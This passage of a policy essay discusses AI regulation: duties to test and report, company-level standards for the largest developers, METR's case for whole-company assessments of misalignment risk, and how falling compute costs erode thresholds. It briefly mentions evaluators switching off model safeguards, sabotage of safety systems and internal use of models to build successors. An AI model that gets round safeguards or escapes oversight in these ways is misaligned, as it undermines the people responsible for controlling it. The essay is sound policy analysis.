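**Duties to test and report** are also the least likely to get ahead of the evidence, since their purpose is to produce it. They would have helped the FTC in a case like Rytr's, where it had a theory of harm but no record of misuse. Testing can be dangerous, though, because evaluators sometimes switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do. Anthropic says it has hardened its test environments after its own incidents. A duty to test should therefore require secure testing. Congress or a state legislature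 would probably have to create the reporting duty.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the standard to companies instead of models. It might cover any developer that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power, perhaps five to ten firms in the United States. The regulator would not have to decide whether the standard covers each new model. It could also consider risks that have little to do with a public release, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or a company using a powerful model internally to design the next one.

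METR's experience supports this approach. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes periodic assessments of a whole company as much more promising for misalignment risks than the usual practice of assessing one model when it goes on sale. A developer may have been using a model in its own research for months before releasing it to the public.

A company threshold will still miss small developers. If the computation needed for a capability falls to an eighth in two years, training that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million, even if computing power became no cheaper. A company could then match a capability that only the leaders once had while spending far too little to fall under the standard. The regulator would get some warning from the leaders' reports. If a large developer reported that a model trained with 10^26 operations could help to build a biological weapon, the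 regulator would have about two years, at the assumed rate, before somebody could train a model with the same capability using an eighth of the computation.
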